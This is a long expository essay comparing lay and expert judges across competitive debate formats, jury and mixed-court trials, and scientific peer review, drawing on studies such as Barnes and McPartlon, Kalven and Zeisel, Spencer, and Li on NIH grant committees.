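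Elasky replies to the charge of evasion that debate corrects itself. If an argument is bad, the other team should explain why, and if the team can't, the argument might be true. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate depends on a similar hope, that a lie is harder to tell than to refute. Elasky's reply works well against one bad argument but less well against 56, because both teams have the same amount of time and a claim that takes five seconds to make may take thirty to refute.

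Grodd thought that judges couldn't really follow the fast speaking, and cited as proof how much evidence they reread after the round. Judges may sometimes reread to fill gaps in their notes, but they can also discover that a quotation doesn't support the claim. A lay judge who never asks for the text will miss this.

The two sides disagree most sharply about what kind of expert a debate judge is. Elasky compares laypeople judging flow debate to laypeople judging Olympic gymnastics or reviewing physics papers. Baldwin had rejected the gymnastics comparison 22 years earlier. If some arguments about justice make sense only to trained debaters, he wrote, then Thomas Aquinas, John Locke and Robert Nozick could not have understood them without first learning about high-school debate. Baldwin thought this absurd, because debaters had not discovered a subject of their own.

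Elasky's comparison with physics is the weaker of the two, because a physics reviewer has subject expertise. A flow judge has practice in judging and belongs to the debaters' community, but doesn't need to know anything about Saudi Arabia. Sometimes subject expertise even gets in the way. Davis describes a science teacher who gets angry when debaters say things about extinction and global warming that he knows are wrong. When they tell him that judges should not intervene, he asks whether they want him to vote for ignorance. The rule against intervening keeps both a judge's opinions and knowledge out of the decision.

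### How contestants choose their judges

By 2003 college tournaments commonly used *mutual preference judging*, a more elaborate version of the rankings Baldwin disliked. That year Jenny Heidt, who directed debate at an Atlanta school and had helped coach a college championship team, explained the method and urged high schools not to adopt it.

Before the tournament, every team rates every judge. Some tournaments use the grades A, B, C and strike, some use nine categories, and others ask for a complete ranking of 150 or more judges. After the organisers pair the teams for a round, a computer looks for a judge whom both teams rated highly and about equally. There are never enough popular judges for every debate, so organisers usually save them for the strongest teams and the deciding rounds. Other debates get a judge whom both teams placed in the middle or near the bottom.

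Heidt reported that nearly every college team could say whether it preferred policy arguments or critiques. The invented ratings below illustrate what happens when a team that prefers policy arguments debates one that prefers critiques.

| Illustration: judge | Policy team's rating | Critique team's rating | Does this judge get the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in policy arguments | A | Strike | No |
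| Specialist in critiques | Strike | A | No |
| Experienced judge who accepts both | B | B | Yes |
| Parent without training | C | C | Only if no B judge is free |

A debate between two policy teams gets the policy specialist, and one between two critique teams gets the critique specialist. Heidt wrote that the two camps' rating sheets often looked like exact opposites, so that "there are almost two judging pools". Some schools almost never met a judge from the other camp, so they could take their preferred style further without losing. She thought this had made their arguments more extreme.

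Coaches also learned to exploit the ratings. Some tracked the points each judge awarded to speakers and preferred the generous judges. Others gave high ratings to judges who were available for only a few rounds, so the computer would have to assign them judges they liked even more for the rest. Almost all teams chose judges who were friendly to their kind of argument.

Elasky defends the system as a remedy for bias. A team can strike a judge it considers unfair, and neither team should have an advantage because both rate the assigned judge about equally. Judges also publish a statement of their beliefs about debate, called a *paradigm*, so that debaters can adapt. A parent may write only that debaters should go slowly, while a former debater may write several hundred words, ask for the text of any speech faster than 300 words a minute and promise to put "tech" before "truth". Such a judge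 will follow the flow even when it favours a claim they doubt.

Equal ratings protect each team from a judge who favours its opponent, but not from a preference both teams share. If both give the parent a C because the parent can't follow spreading, the system treats the teams equally while removing the person most likely to object to spreading. The published statements help a debater explain things to a particular judge, but they also show which weak arguments that judge will accept.

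Heidt did not want people with no training at all to judge policy debate, because she thought that unfair to students who had worked hard. But she wanted to keep the large middle group who could judge intelligently but preferred slower debates. Students and even coaches abused these judges after losing. She proposed instead allowing a small number of strikes, to exclude judges who were drunk, lazy, abusive or personally connected to a debater.

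### Formats founded for ordinary audiences

Mutual preference judging cannot have started the move towards speed, because complaints about speed are older. At the start of the twentieth century, organisers invited governors, court judges and other notable people to decide debates. By the early 1950s, according to Scott's *The Objectivity of Debate Judges* (1954), a typical judge was a coach from another college at the same tournament. Corbit dates complaints about technical debating to the late 1950s. Davis remembers a college coach who blamed Laurence Tribe, later a famous constitutional lawyer, for ruining debate by speaking too fast in a national final in the early 1960s.

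The coaches replaced the governors as judges before debaters sped up, which fits the view that insider judging encourages speed. But Corbit also points to the growing supply of information in the late 1970s, when judges began to expect more sources and debaters spoke faster to fit them in.

Reformers repeatedly tried to start again. The Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA) began in 1971 as an alternative to the National Debate Tournament, which critics said valued speed and neglected presentation. *"Speak a new world!"*, by Simerly, credits CEDA with stressing a balance of analysis, evidence and delivery from its beginning. Corbit reports that speed and abstract philosophical arguments appeared in its tournaments within a few years. For a long time CEDA debated questions of value and changed its topic twice a year, but in 1996 it switched to a single year-long policy topic, as in the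 kind of debate its founders had left. Corbit studied its 2014 championship final and found that debaters used spreading and jargon and that judges' feedback encouraged both.

Corbit gives a similar account of the American Debate Association (founded in 1985) and the National Parliamentary Debate Association (founded in 1991). But Corbit wrote the dissertation to promote a new judging method, so it is not a neutral history. Corbit also offers no measurements of speed over time and at one point describes a league founded in 1981 as a response to the failures of one founded in 1985.

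High-school formats provide better evidence because people who disagree about speed describe the same change there. Lincoln-Douglas debate began around 1980 as a plainer alternative to policy debate, and Public Forum followed in the early 2000s. In 2003 Heidt still wrote that debaters in both formats avoided such extremes, although Baldwin was already complaining about elite Lincoln-Douglas. Elasky, who approves of flow debate, reported that by 2025 it was nearly universal in Lincoln-Douglas on the national circuit of major tournaments and "extremely prevalent" in Public Forum.

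The same formats remained slow elsewhere. Elasky says students will still find lay debate at most county and state tournaments, and at two national tournaments held each June. In Kansas in 2001, Davis thought lay judges must be deciding most rounds. So who judges a format seems to matter more than the purpose it was created for.

Students on the national circuit may have more time, money and coaching than others, which could explain part of the contrast but probably not all of it, because the same students change their style when the judge changes. Elasky observes that debaters with flow training often do extremely well in lay debate too.

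Some leagues have tried to control the judge pool directly. The International Public Debate Association, founded in 1997, uses lay judges instead of coaches and former debaters. The National Educational Debate Association, also founded in 1997, draws half its judges from outside coaching and lets a judge give both teams a loss if neither speaks as a public advocate should. Corbit reports disputes over speed and critiques in both leagues. If that is right, debaters are still tempted to use these tactics before lay judges, but the disputes do not show that the tactics win. The Reagan Foundation has stricter rules for its 2026 contest. It instructs judges to take the role of the average American voter and to lower the score of anyone who uses debate terminology.

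### Trained judges who imagine an ordinary voter

In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world university championships, two teams speak on each side and a panel ranks all four from first to last. The judges are trained, but they are supposed to decide as an *ordinary reasonable voter* would, meaning someone intelligent and open-minded who has no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the motion.

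In *Not a judgement call* (Monash Debating Review, 2012), Block argues that this does not justify recruiting ordinary voters as judges. A voter only has to be persuaded or not, but a judge must rank four teams and explain the ranking. That requires knowing which team first made an argument and which one answered it, even when two teams on the same side may have said similar things. Experienced judges develop shorthand because ordinary note-taking is too slow. Block concludes that an untrained judge will not have good enough notes to decide the debate.

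The rules are also less obvious than they seem. The first team may define the motion more narrowly than its wording suggests, and everyone must then debate the motion as defined. A judge may not disregard an argument just because it seems weak. Block says such rules change how a person listens from the first speech, so it is too late for an experienced judge to explain them afterwards.

Unlike the imaginary voter, real voters also arrive with opinions, and on many motions most people already favour one side. Block considers setting aside one's own beliefs the hardest part of judging, a habit that took years of effort and correction to develop. Block welcomes beginners who intend to learn, but objects to choosing people precisely because they know nothing about debating. Block accepts that competitive debate may therefore not resemble public discussion.

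Scott had tested whether experienced judges could set their opinions aside. At a University of Nebraska tournament in 1951, 44 college coaches recorded their views on the topic and then made 158 decisions. Coaches who strongly favoured the topic were not significantly more likely to vote for the affirmative than coaches who strongly opposed it. Scott found no significant effect of opinion in any of 85 comparisons, some of which used the coaches' ratings of individual speakers. Less experienced coaches were about as impartial as the rest, though their ratings varied more.

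This supports Block's claim that judges can keep their opinions out of a verdict. But all 44 judges were coaches, so the study cannot show that laypeople would have done worse. It covered one topic at one tournament, and once Scott divided the coaches by opinion and experience, some groups must have been too small to reveal a modest bias.

The best available count of lay judges' reasons is also small, covering 45 Public Forum ballots from a New York league that relied mostly on lay volunteers. DebateUS, a debate training site, found that judges had decided 23 of them mainly on the merits of the topic, which was whether South Korea should support anti-missile systems. They had decided another 12 on speaking, including confidence and eye contact, and 10 on the general quality of the debaters' reasoning. A coach writing for DebateUS says lay judges reward the team that speaks and debates better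 overall, without trying to decide which side of the topic is right, but that description fitted fewer than half of the ballots.

Organisers had told these judges to decide on the arguments and reward speaking separately, so the ballots may reflect the training. One person sorted all the ballots, and some of the judges had experience. People can also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds. Even so, the coach who counted the ballots had expected speaking ability to decide most of them, but found it was the main reason in about a quarter.

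### The same debates before lay and experienced panels

Barnes and McPartlon (Monash Debating Review, 2014) had expert and lay judges watch the same debates. Their tournament included 16 of the best British Parliamentary teams and about 16 highly regarded judges from several countries. As lay judges, they recruited 40 staff, faculty members and strong students from the host college with no experience of competitive speaking. At least one panel of three lay judges watched each of the 20 preliminary debates alongside the usual panel. The lay judges then moved to another room and had 15 minutes to agree on a ranking.

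The lay judges received about half an hour of instruction and could take notes if they wished. Barnes and McPartlon asked them to imagine an unbiased, intelligent and educated listener and to rank the teams by how well each would persuade that person. The judges were to reject any claim that such a listener would reject, even if no debater had refuted it, which is the opposite of the flow judge's rule on dropped arguments.

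Barnes and McPartlon compared two rankings by counting how many of the six possible pairs of teams the panels placed in opposite orders. The score runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 6, for fully reversed rankings.

| Pairs of teams in opposite orders | Lay panel compared with experienced panel | Two random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% |
| 3 or 4 | 28% | 46% |
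| 5 or 6 | 0% | 17% |

If untrained people could not follow these debates, their rankings should have been much closer to the last column. So Block's warning seems too strong as a claim about who can rank the teams, though lay judges might still struggle to explain a ranking in detail.

The disagreements were still large enough to change who reached the final. The top team would still have come first on the lay panels' scores, and the second-placed team would have qualified in fourth. The other two finalists came eighth and ninth on those scores and would have missed the final. Teams earned an average of 7.5 points over five rounds, and their totals from the two sets of judges differed by an average of 2.6.

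Experienced judges also disagreed with one another. Each judge wrote down a private ranking before the panel discussed the debate. Barnes and McPartlon added up the differences between each pair of rankings on a panel to get a score from 0 to 12, where higher scores mean more disagreement. Experienced panels averaged 5.9 and lay panels 6.5, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. Random rankings averaged 8.9. No experienced panel began in complete agreement, and about three in ten began with serious disagreements.

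Lay panels differed from experienced panels slightly less than individual experienced judges differed from each other. But this comparison favors the lay panels, because discussion and voting remove some of the mistakes panel members make individually. A fairer test would have needed a second experienced panel in the room, which the tournament didn't have.

Five debates had a second lay panel. The two lay panels differed on an average of 0.8 pairs of teams, compared with 1.4 between the lay and experienced panels in those rooms. Five debates are too few to settle the matter, but if this difference held across many more, it would mean that lay judges share standards that experienced judges don't, and that some of the disagreement is not due to chance. Reputation may also have contributed, because most of the experienced judges probably recognised the debaters and the lay judges did not.

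Both lay and experienced judges tended to favour the opposition team that spoke last and mark down the government team that spoke first, but lay judges did so more strongly. This appears to be a weakness in lay judging, and it can be identified without knowing which team deserved to win. Speaking last may help a team argue better, but that would not explain why lay judges gave the last team a larger advantage than experienced judges who heard the same speeches.

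The debaters at this tournament were trying to persuade the experienced panels, in a format that already expects them to make sense to an ordinary listener. They had no reason to study the lay judges, whose verdicts did not count. If those verdicts had decided the result, the same teams would have had a strong incentive to look for the lay judges' weaknesses, starting with their preference for whoever spoke last.

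## Court records: judges and juries on the same cases

American jury trials reverse the roles in Barnes and McPartlon's debating experiment, where experienced judges decided and lay judges watched. In a trial, the jury decides, while a professional judge hears the same evidence and usually forms an opinion about the verdict. Researchers have collected those opinions in thousands of real trials.

### The judge's private verdict

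A simpler method is to compare conviction rates in jury trials with those in trials before a judge alone. *Trials Judges and Juries* makes this comparison and reports that juries convicted people accused of serious crimes more often than judges did. But defendants can often choose who tries them, so judges and juries hear different cases.

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel avoided this problem in *The American Jury* (1966) by asking judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. According to Goldstein's (1967) review of the book, they wrote to 3,500 judges and about 550 took part. The replies covered 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s.

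Almost 50 years later, *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with serious criminal cases from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges recorded their own verdict before the jury returned, so the jury's decision could not influence it. Jurors also filled in questionnaires, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had relied on judges to explain what jurors thought.

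| Share of criminal trials | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. These figures count each hung jury (one that cannot reach a verdict) as half a conviction and half an acquittal. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the later study, 67 juries reached a verdict the judge would not have given, and 51 of them acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

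Agreement between judges and juries varied widely by location, from 89% in Phoenix and 88% in Los Angeles to 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. Juries in Phoenix were, if anything, harsher than judges, though the two disagreed in only nine cases there. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into such contrasts, because prosecutors and defence lawyers in different cities send different kinds of cases to trial.

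### Why juries are more lenient

Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries require stronger evidence to convict than judges do. They asked judges to rate the evidence from 1 (very weak for the prosecution) to 7 (very strong). In cases rated 4, judges would have convicted about 65% of the time and juries convicted about half the time. In cases rated 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Judges were also more likely than juries to convict when the researchers used the jurors' ratings of the evidence instead.

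An older survey they cite suggests the opposite. Simon and Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. The judges answered 89% and the jurors 79%, which would make jurors more willing to convict. Few people have to put a number on their doubts, so the answers may reveal little about how the judges and jurors would vote.

Kalven and Zeisel also thought that jurors followed their own sense of justice when the evidence was close. In *Liberation Reconsidered*, Farrell and Givelber (2010) describe this as close evidence having "liberated" jurors from the law. Goldstein lists some of the reasons that moved jurors, such as that the defendant had already suffered enough or that many people did the same thing. A judge would treat these as legally irrelevant. A jury that acquits for such a reason may have understood the case but disagreed with the law.

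If clever lawyers often fooled juries but not judges, judges should have often given this as a reason for disagreeing with juries. Kalven and Zeisel found that a difference in skill between the lawyers was only a minor cause of disagreement. This is some of the best evidence from real trials against the idea that laypeople fall for courtroom performance, but it misses cases where a performance fools both the judge and the jury, because they then agree and the judge has no disagreement to explain.

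Goldstein raised two further objections. The judges may have attributed to jurors the motives that lawyers expect jurors to have. The judges' own verdicts were also hypothetical, and a judge who says "guilty" on a questionnaire might hesitate if the decision could send someone to prison. The replication reduced the first problem by questioning jurors directly, but it did not reduce the second.

Lack of education does not seem to explain the disagreements either. Eisenberg and colleagues scored jurors' education from 1 (did not finish high school) to 5 (postgraduate study). Juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted averaged 3.62, and juries that agreed with the judge to convict averaged 3.46. Juries that convicted when the judge would have acquitted had the lowest average, 3.18. The pattern weakened after adjusting for differences between cities, but it does not support the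 idea that better-educated jurors would think more like judges.

### Do juries get lost in complicated cases?

If technical evidence confuses laypeople more than judges, the two should disagree more often as cases get harder. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, looked for this pattern in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges. They distinguished three kinds of complexity in the judges' answers: complicated evidence, complicated law and the quantity of information. None was significantly related to how often judge and jury agreed.

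Eisenberg and colleagues found much the same in their four cities, at least for the great majority of cases.

| Judge's rating of the evidence | Trials | Judge and jury agree | Judge would convict, jury acquits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 172 | 76% | 17% |
| Medium complexity | 104 | 81% | 15% |
| High complexity | 13 | 54% | 38% |

The bottom row might indicate a real problem, but it covers only 13 trials, so the underlying agreement rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. When jurors rated the complexity themselves, they agreed with the judge in 13 of the 16 most complex cases. Kalven and Zeisel also had few hard cases, with judges calling 86% of trials easy to comprehend and only 2% very difficult. These studies are good evidence that juries can follow an ordinary trial, but they tell us little about the technical cases that worry critics most.

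Kalven and Zeisel had another reason for thinking that jurors understood the evidence. According to *Jury Research in America*, they assumed that confused juries would err in both directions, whereas real juries nearly always erred towards leniency. But confusion could also lead to leniency, because the prosecution has to prove its case and a juror who cannot follow the laboratory evidence has a good reason to acquit. In civil trials, where neither side has such a heavy burden, judges and juries agreed just as often and their disagreements favoured neither side, as one would expect if some of the leniency in criminal trials came from confusion.

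The stability of agreement is therefore better evidence than its direction. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that judges and juries agreed in 79% of Kalven and Zeisel's personal injury cases, and that the difficulty of a case did not affect how often they agreed.

Even this compares juries with only one kind of expert. A criminal court judge has long experience of judging cases but may know no more chemistry than the jurors. If both misunderstand a forensic report, they will probably agree. They may also agree for different reasons. *Complex scientific testimony* (1996) reports an experiment in which mock jurors gave weight to an expert witness's credentials only when the testimony was very complex. Testing whether juries understand chemistry would require comparing them with chemists.

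### From agreement to accuracy

*Judges and Juries* (2018) acknowledges that no data can establish for certain whether the judge or the jury is right when they disagree. But in a criminal trial with two possible verdicts, one or the other must be wrong. Excluding hung juries, judges and juries disagreed in 23% of the later trials, so their error rates must add up to at least 23%.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, took this reasoning further. Let *q* be the jury's average chance of being right and *j* the judge's. If their errors are independent and every case is equally hard, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

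agreement = *jq* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *q*)

If judge and jury are also equally accurate, *j* can be replaced by *q*. Writing *a* for the agreement rate and solving for *q* gives

*q* = ½ × [1 + √(2*a* − 1)]

Agreement was 76.9% in the later study, so *q* is about 87%, or one wrong verdict in eight. The 79.8% agreement in the 1950s trials gives 89%, or one in nine. The equation has a second solution, about 13% for the later trials, because a judge and jury who are both nearly always wrong agree as often as a pair who are both nearly always right. Spencer uses the higher solution and acknowledges that it may overstate the jury's accuracy.

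The estimate is also likely to be too high because judge and jury can make the same mistakes. If hearing the same witnesses makes them agree 11.5 percentage points more often than they would if they decided independently, the jury's estimated accuracy in the later trials falls from 87% to 78%.

Spencer treats 87% as a ceiling for juries, but that also requires judges to be at least as accurate as juries. If judges are ten points better, the formula gives 92% for judges and 82% for juries. If juries are ten points better, the figures are reversed. We cannot tell from the agreement rate which is right, because swapping *j* and *q* leaves the equation unchanged. Anyone asking whether professionals judge better than laypeople cannot assume that they do, though Spencer has sensible reasons for favouring judges: they have more experience, know the law and sometimes see evidence that the jury does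 not.

Whether a verdict is right also depends on what "right" means. A jury that acquits a guilty person because the prosecution failed to prove its case has applied the law correctly but reached a factually wrong result. Spencer's simple formula works for either meaning, as long as the same one is used throughout.

To estimate wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, Spencer built a second model that also used the ratings of the evidence. It treats each defendant's true guilt as unknown and estimates the error rates that best fit the observed verdicts and ratings. In one of the two versions Spencer trusted most, an estimated 28 of every 100 defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted about 7 of those 28, and judges would have convicted about 10. Of the 72 guilty defendants, juries acquitted about 10, and judges would have acquitted one or two.

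Judges are slightly more accurate than juries overall, at 88% against 83%, but more likely to convict an innocent defendant. On these figures, juries would be the better choice for anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is more than about two and a half times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. American law strongly favours weighting the two errors this way.

The estimates are too uncertain to settle the choice between judges and juries. The differences in wrongful convictions and overall accuracy are each barely larger than their standard errors, which measure how far chance could shift them. The model may also class people as not guilty only because the evidence against them was weak. Spencer wrote that the figures justified only further studies.

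### Lawyers who return to the same judges

Unlike a jury, the justices of the US Supreme Court may hear the same advocates for decades. Neal Katyal argued his fiftieth case there in 2023, nearly two decades after his first, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *The Supreme Court Where Everyone Knows Your Name* (2023), which calls the small group of regular advocates "an institution of familiarity".

Lazarus (2016), in *Advocacy Matters*, found that the Court accepted these regulars' petitions at a significantly higher rate than other lawyers' and that the regulars also won more of the cases it heard. Businesses made up a disproportionate share of their clients. A study by Kevin McGuire, described in *Experience Matters*, found the same advantage at the petition stage in data from the late 1970s and early 1980s.

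Skill must explain some of this. Justice Robert Jackson, who had often argued before the Court, thought a lawyer "at ease in its presence" had some advantage over a stranger. But well-known lawyers can turn down weak cases, and rich clients can hire them for strong ones. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, points out that the two sides often differ in resources and that experienced lawyers more often represent the petitioner, the party asking the Court to change a lower court's decision. Petitioners win most of the cases the Court agrees to hear, whoever represents them.

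This makes raw win rates hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can’t Win Them All* reports that first-time advocates for petitioners won 51.8% of their cases against star opponents, and concludes that the stars have only a slight edge. But 51.8% may be low for petitioners, so it should be compared with the win rate of similar petitioners who faced ordinary opponents.

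Nelson and Epstein, in *Human Capital in Court*, ask the better question of whether experienced lawyers achieve more than they would have as novices. This partly separates experience from talent, but it cannot separate what the lawyers have learned about arguing from what the justices have learned about the lawyers.

Justices can pay more attention to familiar lawyers without being biased. The Court rejects nearly all petitions, and a lawyer's record of bringing important cases is a reason to read that lawyer's next petition carefully. Goldman would call this using an expert's past record. It becomes a problem if an equally important petition from an unknown lawyer gets less attention, and a study of win rates cannot measure how often that happens.

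A specialised court can be even more insular. In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which now hears almost all US patent appeals. Its judges develop expertise in patent law, and some practised it before joining the court. But when several appeals courts handle the same kind of dispute, their disagreements draw attention to doubtful rules, and a single national court removes that check. A mistaken Federal Circuit rule can govern patent cases nationwide until the Supreme Court or Congress corrects it.

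In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid way of deciding whether an invention was too obvious to patent. Generalist justices thereby overruled specialist judges on a convention the specialists had developed. This doesn't establish that the generalists had the better patent policy, because the Supreme Court's rulings bind the Federal Circuit whether or not they are better.

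### Citizens and professionals on one bench

Nearly two-thirds of countries give laypeople some part in deciding criminal cases, according to *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024). Many use *mixed courts*, in which citizens and professional judges decide together. The professionals contribute knowledge of the law and the citizens contribute a wider range of experience, but court records suggest that the professionals usually get their way.

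In the Argentine province of Córdoba, eight citizens sit with three professional judges, one of whom votes only to break a tie. María Inés Bergoglio examined the votes on 721 defendants tried between 2005 and 2017. The citizens could have outvoted the professionals every time, but Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues report in *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts* that they almost never did. More than three-quarters of the verdicts were unanimous. When the two groups disagreed, the citizens tended to be more lenient, as American juries are.

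In Japan, six citizens sit with three professional judges, and a majority must include at least one of the judges. The country introduced this system in 2009, partly because of wrongful convictions in death penalty cases. The conviction rate had been almost 100%, and it stayed at or above 98% in the first decade. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues suggest that the citizens may have had little influence, or that prosecutors may now bring only their strongest cases, but the conviction rate alone is not enough to show which is right.

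An older study of German mixed courts by Casper and Zeisel found that lay judges rarely changed a verdict on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Perhaps lay judges defer to the professional judges on what they regard as legal questions but feel entitled to an opinion about punishment.

High agreement on a mixed court is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgment than agreement between a judge and a separate jury. Jurors in the American studies could not hear the judge's private verdict, but citizens on a mixed court may hear the professionals' opinions before forming their own. The votes in Córdoba would look the same whether the professionals persuaded the eight citizens with good arguments or the citizens simply followed them. If the citizens simply followed, their votes would add nothing to the court's accuracy.

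Lay judges also start with less information and authority. Hans and colleagues report that lay judges usually have not seen the case file beforehand, and that a professional presides over the trial. Lay judges speak up more when they know the subject or when the professional invites their views. Some courts recruit them for their knowledge. An Austrian labour court, for example, combines a trained judge with one lay judge representing employers and another representing employees.

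Recruitment can make lay judges resemble professional judges. In Germany, political parties propose many of the candidates, and courts often reappoint people with what one researcher calls "a judge-like social background and attitude". Lay judges are supposed to represent the public, but in Germany and several other countries they are more likely than the average citizen to be older, male, educated and well off.

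Some countries are expanding the role of citizens in court, while others are reducing it. By 2024, 11 of Argentina's 23 provinces had passed laws for all-citizen criminal juries, and Taiwan had recently brought citizens into its courts. Norway replaced juries with mixed courts, and its last jury verdict came in 2019. Opponents complain that juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Spain's experience suggests that requiring reasons is not enough to solve this, because in the early years of its jury system, judges found the written reasons inadequate in nearly half of cases.

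Critics in several countries also blame jurors' prejudices for low conviction rates in rape trials. Hans and colleagues point out that much of this debate lacks a comparison with how professional judges would decide the same cases. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether replacing juries with judges would remove the prejudice or only make it harder to see.

Mixed courts can find out what their citizens think before the professional judges speak. South Korea partly separates the two stages. Its jurors give an advisory verdict, but must consult the judge if they are not unanimous. In Córdoba, some citizens told researchers that professional judges had pressured them. In 2017 the province's highest court ruled that the citizens should first discuss each case on their own.

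## Peer review: records and field experiments on expert insiders

Peer review usually has no lay judges, unlike mixed courts, where citizens sit beside professionals. Scientists review papers and grant proposals from others in their field. These reviewers are insider judges, and unlike most debate judges, they usually have subject expertise too. Many are also contestants, because they submit their own work to the same journals and funders.

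Reviewers normally advise someone else, who makes the decision. A journal editor invites a few specialists to comment on a manuscript, and may let the authors suggest some names. A large conference assigns thousands of papers to thousands of reviewers, often after asking them which papers they would like to read. Senior researchers called area chairs then weigh the reviews.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses standing committees to review grant applications. Each committee has 15 to 30 permanent members, who are scientists serving four-year terms, and another 10 to 20 temporary members who join as needed. As Li (2013) explains in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, up to three members read an application first. The committee then discusses the stronger applications, and every member votes on them. Applicants usually know who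 most of the permanent members are, and they can request a committee and generally get their first choice. But most applicants have only one or two scientifically suitable committees, so they have less control over their judges than a debate team filling in a preference sheet.

### Better information and favouritism at the NIH

A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant may recognise a good idea that others would miss, but may also want more money to go to that line of research. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found both effects in NIH decisions and concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The figures in the 2013 draft of this study differ somewhat from the published ones, but they show how Li separated the two effects.

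Li needed to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched 93,558 applications to papers that the same applicants published on the same topic around that time, then counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

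A committee member counted as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with merit. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence, since they typically take on eight to ten applications at a meeting while temporary members take one or two. Permanent and temporary members otherwise have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

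In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = *a* × *P* + *b* × *Q* + *c* × *Q* × *R* + other terms

where *P* is the number of close permanent members, *Q* is the quality of the application, and *R* is 1 if any permanent member is close and 0 if none is. Favouritism appears in *a*, which raises the chances of good and bad applications equally. Better information appears in *c*, which strengthens the link between quality and success.

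In Li's draft, the NIH funded about 21% of applications. Favouritism added half a percentage point to an applicant's chance of funding for each close permanent member, about as much as 75 extra citations. An extra 100 citations raised the chance by 0.67 points when no permanent member was close and by 1.09 points when one was. Counting both effects, each additional close permanent member improved the odds of funding by 3.1% in relative terms. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives Li's published figure as 2.2%.

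Li then estimated which applications would have won if committees had treated close applicants like everyone else. Only 2.7% of decisions would have changed, but the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, puts the loss at around 3% in its summary, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

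One objection is that close reviewers may see value that citation counts miss, in which case their apparent favouritism is really good judgement. Li replies that citations would then predict close reviewers' decisions less well, when in fact they predict them better. This is reasonable, but close reviewers also belong to the group that will later do much of the citing, so they may partly be predicting what their own specialty will like.

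Closeness also mattered less than which committee an applicant faced. In the draft, between a quarter and a third of committees were less likely to fund applications whose work went on to receive more citations. Some of these committees may have had other goals, such as supporting new investigators.

### When closeness makes reviewers harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers gave lower scores to work closer to their own. The team ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities, and reviewers had no contact with one another.

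Researchers who had never published on these diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than researchers who had. Boudreau and colleagues also measured closeness by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's publications. The most distant reviewers gave scores roughly one point higher than the closest reviewers did. Counting only the closest reviewer's score would have moved a proposal's rank by an average of 32 places.

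Boudreau and colleagues found little sign that rivalry explained the harshness. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own field, with no sudden drop for direct competitors, and senior and junior reviewers behaved alike. The researchers think specialists give lower scores because they notice more problems. Any medical researcher may be able to see a proposal's promise, but only someone who has tried the experiment can see why it will fail.

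Reviewers who notice more problems don't necessarily reach more accurate verdicts. Nobody knew which proposals deserved funding, and the evidence that specialists ranked them better is indirect. After Boudreau and colleagues removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the specialists' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the wider group's. That would happen if the specialists saw real strengths or flaws that the wider group missed, or if they shared a professional prejudice.

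Severe reviewing does clear harm when some proposals get harsher reviewers than others. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but a specialist gives one a 5 and a reviewer whose work is further from the topic gives the other a 6. The second proposal wins because nobody qualified looked for its flaws.

Li's finding and this one can both be true, because they concern different kinds of closeness. An NIH reviewer who has cited an applicant has found that person's work useful, while two scientists who share keywords may disagree about everything. NIH reviewers also knew the applicants' names and could argue for them in a meeting, and Boudreau and colleagues mention both differences. Li's comparison also holds the total number of close members fixed, so it measures the value of having supporters in influential seats. A specialist could find more faults than anyone else in a colleague's application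 and still argue for funding it.

The medical school's reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals, but that finding depends heavily on statistical adjustment. With adjustments for the topic, the author's record and the proposal's format, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel. Without any adjustments, the gap is 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

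Even the reviewers furthest from the subject were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment compares experts close to the subject with more distant ones and cannot show how laypeople would have scored the proposals.

### Schools of thought and famous names

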